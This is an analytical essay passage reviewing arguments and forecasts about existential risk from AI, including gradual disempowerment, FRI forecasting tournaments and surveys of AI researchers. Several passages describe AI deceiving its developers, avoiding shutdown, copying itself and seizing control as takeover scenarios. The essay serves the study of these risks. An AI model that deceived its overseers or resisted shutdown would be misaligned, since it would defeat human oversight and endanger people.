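In his keynote, Narayanan imagines slow change leading to AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people. He calls the consequences for human dignity and democracy catastrophic, even if the systems are perfectly aligned.

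This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. But Narayanan and Kapoor say Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers such as hackers, while they worry about the growing inequality and concentrated power that come with ordinary capitalism. They also think such harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

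*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over institutions gradually. Institutions serve people tolerably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People who are badly treated can therefore withhold their labour or money. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute in most of these roles, people lose that leverage. For example, a state that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have much less reason to do what its citizens wanted.

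Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that does not, and a government that protects those managers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can then spend the money on weakening the rules that slow it. All of this can happen without any AI system planning it or disobeying its owner. The loss of human influence becomes permanent if people decide to reverse it only after they have nothing left that companies and governments need.

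Slow diffusion does not protect against this, because the mechanism works through diffusion, but it does give people longer to notice and respond. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, was still discussing the idea in June 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role that gives them influence, but the evidence on jobs so far suggests otherwise. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be close to extinct within five years, but Narayanan reports that their employment has grown. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. Narayanan expects people to become more like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting.

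But translators kept their jobs in a world where people still made nearly all the decisions. A crane operator's job is safe only while a crane works better with an operator than without one. Narayanan himself thinks that keeping people in charge will take hard political work, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. They disagree more about whether that work will succeed than about what would happen if people didn't try.

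A gradual risk from AI can be tiny over ten years and large over a lifetime. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points each year as people hand over more decisions to AI. The cumulative risk is about 0.5% after ten years and about 25% after 75. The numbers are illustrative, and the hazard could just as well fall as institutions adapt. But someone who accepted them could dismiss the scenario in *AI 2027* entirely and still think AI was among the greatest dangers of the century.

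### Can current methods get there?

Some people think the risk is close to zero because language models are a dead end. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as planning and an understanding of the physical world.

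Strong versions of this view are hard to maintain after 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid.

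The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus reasons that AGI would not have needed him. That seems right, but needing a brilliant partner to solve the most famous problem in mathematics is a much smaller limitation than sceptics used to describe, and it gives little reason for confidence about 2036, let alone 2100.

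Narayanan has a more careful version of the argument. AI does best at verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and writing a proof in Lean is about as verifiable as a task can be. But nobody has a good test for creativity. People working on a hard problem gradually find better ways of representing it, and may be able to solve it when they return the next day. Narayanan thinks today's systems cannot do this, though he calls his ideas about creativity hypotheses.

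Narayanan illustrated the gap with a quip by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Four months later Patel had changed his position, in large part because of progress on verifiable tasks. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The two now draw opposite conclusions from the same pattern, and their disagreement depends on how much of AI research a computer can score. Narayanan accepts that speed and efficiency are easy to score. To test the rest, his team is giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but not yet published, then asking those people to judge the results. He had no detailed findings in July.

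### Can the feedback loop run away?

A different group of sceptics accepts that AI will improve AI but doubts that the process will explode. An older post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, has a simple mathematical version. Let I be a machine's intelligence. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I, then dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If designing better machines has strongly diminishing returns, as playing better chess does, the rate might be proportional only to the logarithm of I:

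dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post leaves open which equation is right and argues only that an explosion is far from guaranteed.

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates from current data, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. At a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed, feedback adds only about 11–25% to whatever people achieve by other means. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, which suggests a stronger effect. But a doubled pace of progress does not prove that the loop will sustain itself, since a loop with half the strength needed would also double total progress before fading out.

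*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, examines how long each cycle of AI improvement takes. Suppose every generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If the first takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years. Capability would approach infinity at the two-year mark. But if the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … of a year, the total time has no limit, and capability grows faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Ord shows that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per generation falls toward zero very quickly, which is hard if each generation needs a long training run.

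That makes the most extreme scenarios less likely, but a catastrophe does not require infinite growth. If the time per generation stopped falling at one month, capability would still double twelve times in a year, increasing by a factor of 4,096. Naam, too, expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Neither argument comes close to showing that the risk is zero.

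### Is killing everyone too hard?

Human extinction is difficult to cause, with or without AI. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, keep itself running without human help, and deceive people in the process. They considered this immensely difficult but could not rule it out.

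Their findings are a good reason to consider extinction less likely than existential catastrophe in general, since permanent disempowerment leaves people alive. An AI that killed everyone in 2030 would soon have nobody to maintain its power plants or make its chips. Enough capable robots would mostly remove that obstacle, so it reduces the risk more in the next decade than over a century.

### Would anyone hand over that much power?

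Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give a misaligned AI enough power to take over. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that such a system would fail at simpler tasks long before it had that chance. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a store, its owners would shut it down. Because organizations give important work only to systems that have behaved well in less important work, they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

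Narayanan and Kapoor's filter should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it does much less to catch the deceptive systems that concern Carlsmith. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect it. They also acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Their case therefore depends on the assumption that detection will keep up as the models improve.

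The argument also assumes that organizations trust AI only after it has proved reliable. The AI Futures Project offers a counterexample from July 2025, when the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

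## Forecasting tournaments with several time horizons

Ana and Ben, the hypothetical forecasters who agree on the long-run risk but expect it at different times, would give the same answer if asked only whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe. To tell them apart, researchers need the same people's forecasts for several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has run two such studies. The larger one produced estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The smaller one was an eight-week attempt to find out why such estimates differ.

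### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI asked 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war and AI. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. They revised their forecasts over four stages while working in teams, and FRI offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

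The tournament defined an AI *catastrophe* as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Extinction* included any fall in the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
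| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither question covers permanent disempowerment. Someone who considers that the likeliest disaster could give a low answer to both.

The groups disagree about the timing of the risk as well as its total. The experts' estimate for extinction by 2050 is more than a third of their estimate for 2100, while the superforecasters' is about a thirteenth. The experts' medians imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.04% from then until 2100. The superforecasters' yearly risk rises nearly fivefold between the same periods, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. For catastrophes that leave most people alive, though, both groups' medians imply the highest yearly risk between 2030 and 2050. These calculations are rough because the median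 for each date may come from a different person.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. Although the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks.

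### Disagreement about the near future

The experts' median probability of extinction is about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. While the ratio shrinks, the gap grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The ratio is more useful for comparing AI with other unlikely dangers. For 2030, the experts' median is one in five thousand and the superforecasters' is one in a million.

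People within each group disagreed even more. Several superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and among the others the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all the AI experts' answers for 2100 fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, while their answers for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

Some of this is to be expected from the formula for combining arrival and conditional risk. For AI to cause extinction by 2030, advanced AI has to arrive within eight years of the tournament, turn out to be dangerous, and do its harm almost at once. If one person's estimate for each step is ten times another's, their final estimates will differ by a factor of a thousand. By 2100 there is much more time for these steps to happen, so the estimates for each are less likely to be tiny.

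But some of the spread is probably noise. Few people have practice telling a chance of one in a hundred thousand from one in a hundred million. The wording of a question can also change small probabilities enormously. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell roughly a millionfold. FRI's forecasters were more careful than the public, but the difference between four zeros and six in someone's figure for 2030 still means little.

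### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn more for predicting them accurately. There is some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-range questions.

In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

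This is a weak reason to prefer the low numbers. Superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' views, but no better at predicting the experts' views. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and knowing what one's colleagues think about AI is different from knowing what AI will do.

There are also reasons to doubt the experts' numbers. Of all the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement treats AI as a leading danger. FRI's briefing on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so some people may have chosen a number near 5% without thinking much about it themselves.

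### If AGI arrives by 2070

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that changes the world about as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1% for extinction by 2100 and was 3% for extinction by 2200. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and their median for 2200 was 7%.

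So the superforecasters thought that most of the danger from an AGI built by 2070 would come after 2100, while the experts thought that nearly all of it would come before. The superforecasters resemble Dev, who expects the harm to take decades. The two groups' conditional estimates differ sixfold for 2100 but only about twofold for 2200. This comparison is loose because the follow-up survey did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, though the superforecasters considered other causes much less likely.

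The superforecasters last updated their estimates on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and these answers suggest how those estimates might have changed since then. Both groups expected AI to take years longer than it did to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a superforecaster now thinks AGI by 2070 is very likely because of that progress, the conditional answers suggest a risk nearer 1% than 0.2% by 2100. That is still far below the experts' estimate, so being wrong about the speed of AI progress would explain only part of the gap.

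### Eight weeks of argument

Despite the prizes for persuasion, the tournament changed few minds. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 FRI tested both suspicions with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

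FRI recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and held a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks.

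The study defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This very strict definition, like the tournament's questions, excludes permanent disempowerment.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The two groups' ranges never overlapped. After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%.

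The sceptics had little influence even on the concerned group's small shift. Six members of that group lowered their estimates, and three of those cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after GPT-4's release that March. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

The sceptics' numbers are low partly because killing everyone is difficult. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, roughly ten times the figure for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group gave 32%, so a large disagreement remains even when the question allows for survivors.

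### Powerful AI by 2100, and then what?

The two sides almost agreed on how likely powerful AI was to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

FRI asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

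Sceptics had different reasons for expecting powerful AI within 77 years but no AI takeover for another 350. Some thought the last few percent of tasks would be the hardest and would keep people necessary, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others expected robots to lag well behind AI's mental abilities, and thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

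If "advanced" AI means very capable AI, the sceptics therefore resemble Cora, who expects it fairly soon and considers it safe. If it means AI that can outmatch humanity, they are closer to Ben, who doubts it will arrive for a long time. Arguments about AI timelines can go wrong partly because two people may agree on a date for AGI while one of them thinks the dangerous kind of AI is centuries further off.

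The displacement question is hard to interpret, however. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), asked whether displacement would include people taking the advice of AI systems that truly represented their interests, or slowly turning themselves into artificial minds. The gap between 2045 and 2450 is too large to come only from such ambiguities. Neither date is a forecast of disaster, though, and some participants did not regard displacement as necessarily bad.

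### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

Surprisingly, the two sides in the study gave similar total probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years. The set includes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
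| Wider set, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Wider set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Wider set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Wider set, at any time to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The last row covers more outcomes as well as a longer period than the first, so comparing the two doesn't establish that the sceptics accept the danger and merely expect it later. Widening the outcomes while keeping the date at 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to less than 5, and extending the period then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, though, widening the outcomes increases the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period then reduces it to 10.

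Much of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from outcomes that may not be existential. Their median probability of a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI was 4%, twice the concerned group's. They gave a 0.02% chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, while the concerned group gave 12%. A few miserable decades would count toward the 30%, so that figure cannot be used as the sceptics' long-run estimate of existential catastrophe, which the study did not ask for.

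As Rosenberg and colleagues say, the sceptics spread their probability over the thousand years more evenly than the concerned group, who put nearly all of theirs before 2100, though the sceptics' spread is still quite uneven. Their medians work out at about 0.10 percentage points a year until 2100, 0.12 in the following century and 0.02 after that. About half of their total falls before 2200. The medians for the three periods add up to roughly 40% rather than 30%, because the 30% comes from a separate question about whether none of these things would happen, and medians need not add up.

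A 7.6% chance of something this bad within a lifetime is cause for concern. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

### The search for a crux

FRI hoped that the groups could find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Anyone who learned the answers would then have a better idea of which side to believe about 2100. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 candidates. For the most promising, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

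Those answers have to fit together. If U is a catastrophe by 2100 and C is the crux event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

This limits how much a very confident person can expect to learn. A sceptic with a P(U) of 0.1% cannot think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because that chance alone would put their current P(U) above 0.1%.

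The crux that would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

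| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake begin 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake hardly would. Without one, the gap would shrink to 19 points. Averaging their odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the expected reduction is about 5% of the disagreement.

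Even this small narrowing of the gap depends on averaging their views. If Yael's 31.5% is the right chance of a positive finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction. The gap narrows on average only if Blake's estimate gets some weight, which makes a positive finding less likely than Yael thinks.

The typical sceptic would react more strongly than Blake. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but would still leave a wide gap. The concerned participants disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others said it would slightly reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch these abilities in time.

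Several events that often come up in public arguments about AI would have changed the median participant's forecast very little. American economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030, or a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, would have made no difference to either side. If AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, both close to their final forecasts. AI has now solved many such problems, which is strong evidence about how capable it is, but these participants mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do.

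The participants disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate, eight would lower it, and four would leave it unchanged. Some said that such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

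The answers to these conditional questions were also unstable. One was about two separate disasters by 2030 in which AI killed increasing numbers of people. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the median concerned forecaster put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. One concerned forecaster gave 90% and another gave 6%.

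FRI has continued the search with *conditional trees*, branching diagrams that give the probability of each event if the events before it have happened. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each answer would be about extinction by 2100. The interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That is an improvement, but the panel was small and the popular questions had not been written to serve as cruxes.

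### Why neither side moved

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the collaboration, FRI asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though three of the concerned were not.

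Scholars sometimes change their minds during adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run new studies together, and one reported learning when each side's intuition held. FRI's participants, by contrast, could only exchange arguments about the distant future, and many already knew the main ones.

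The sceptics and the concerned participants also started from different defaults. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, said the sceptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities. Teshi and others on the concerned side listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplied those probabilities. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Which method fits depends on whether, after an AI's first attempt at gaining power fails, people fix the problem for good or someone else's AI tries again the next year. Much of the superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith over whether AI failures would grow into disempowerment comes from this same difference.

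Neither side trusted the other's judgment very much. The best crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, so participants were probably not planning simply to copy other people's opinions.

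Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation for why forecasts moved so little in the 2022 tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-range questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

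This fits the facts, but sincere belief would also explain them. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is a few decades away will also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's concern are better evidence of bias, because FRI could check them. A sceptic who gives 0.0001% for 2100 also runs no more risk of embarrassment than someone who gives 50%.

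### How much the probabilities can show

These studies are good evidence of what people believe and how their beliefs fit together. For example, they show that a group of careful sceptics can expect powerful AI this century and still put the risk of extinction far below 1%. The studies are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. On some kinds of political question, experts' 25-year forecasts have been more accurate than simple extrapolation from past rates, though much less accurate than their forecasts over two years or less. Nobody has a track record on 77-year forecasts. Very small probabilities are hard to check over any time horizon, because it would take something like a million separate forecasts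 of "one in a million" to tell whether they were about right.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that single probabilities are often the wrong tool because the uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It recommends reporting two numbers: *belief*, which is how far the evidence supports an outcome, and *plausibility*, which is how far the evidence leaves that outcome possible. Suppose that one face of a die has a star, two are blank, and three are covered up. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6, and only uncovering a face can narrow that range.

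This is a more honest way to describe what people know about AI, but the range may be too wide to help anyone decide what to do. If a plausible case exists for both the one in a billion given by Claire, a sceptic in the 2023 study, and the 55% at which a concerned participant ended, the range covers more than half of all possible probabilities. Governments and companies still have to choose how much effort to put into the problem, and that choice implies a rough view of where in the range the truth lies.

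The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare the tournament participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, to find out whether people who forecast accurately over short periods also do so over long ones. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study will also resolve by 2030.

Humanity's survival to 2030 will do almost nothing to settle the disagreement over AI risk, because both groups in the tournament expected it. The median superforecaster gave a 99.9999% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the median AI expert gave 99.98%.

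## Surveys of researchers and statements by insiders

The forecasters in FRI's studies spent weeks on their estimates, but there were fewer than 200 of them. Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people, but each spends perhaps fifteen minutes on the whole questionnaire. Very few people inside AI companies make public statements, but those who do can see work that outsiders can't.

### One question in three wordings

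The often-quoted 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. From October 5 to 24, 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the medians and means, and the last column comes from the 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

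| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| First question, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the first question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

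The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet its median is twice as high, and the gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The wording alone can change the typical answer this much, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because this risk is conditional on such machines existing, it should be at least as high as the risk in the first row if most of the danger comes from them. The mean is lower than in the first row, possibly because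 respondents assign less to any one outcome when they have to divide 100% among five.

These answers are now three years old, and opinions have probably changed since. FRI runs a monthly panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026 both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another wave in 2024, but in June 2026 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

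Researchers can expect AI to have a larger impact without raising their estimate of the risk. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. FRI's survey from May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, separates the two better. It asked for many of the forecasts under several stated scenarios of AI progress, so readers can see how much of the danger respondents attribute to speed.

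### What the 100-year limit changed

The 100-year limit left the median estimate at 5%, but lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and the share of respondents giving 10% or more from 47% to 41%. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the average risk falls within a century.

Of the two hypothetical forecasters who put the long-run risk at 20%, Ana would still answer nearly 20% with the time limit, while Ben would answer about 5% because he expects advanced AI to arrive mostly after 2100. The researchers as a group look much more like Ana. But different people answered the two versions of the question, and many of those who saw no date may have been thinking of roughly a century anyway.

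A 5% risk over a century also does not show how much of that risk falls in the first ten years. AI Impacts did not ask about extinction within ten years, so its survey is evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they consider it urgent.

### Who answered and who refused

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The invitation offered payment and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Worried researchers might still have been more willing to respond, so Grace looked separately at those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and found that their median was also 5%.

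That is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the headline figure. It also raises a small problem for the survey, because people who have barely considered a question may write down a small round number. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

Some people also refuse because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If enough researchers declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate the field's concern.

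From an informal poll of twelve people, Grace very roughly guesses that about 10% of non-respondents had reasons of this kind for not taking part. They would make up 8.5% of the 20,000. If they had all answered 0%, and the other non-respondents had answered like the people who took part, the overall median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which is still 5%. Refusals of this kind would have to be considerably more common than Grace thinks to change the median.

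Open Philanthropy was one of the survey's two funders and also paid for FRI's adversarial collaboration. Grace says that money for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Funders may have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over what they find.

In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, asking the more open question of what worried them most (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). One member of the team, Karanam, writes that the answers told "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%, so the survey may have its own selection problems.

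The two surveys are compatible, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance. In AI Impacts' own survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals ranked only seventh and tenth out of eleven by the number of respondents who were extremely concerned.

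Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to learn them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

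### Asking people who already work on the problem

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

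This median is five times the one from 2023, but the choice of people could explain the whole difference, since those who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. One in ten of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything. The median among those researchers alone would have been 25% or more.

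Self-selection can strongly affect survey answers even when the respondents aren't experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question. These were mainly people who had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, although the altered wording and two more years of AI progress may also have raised their answers.

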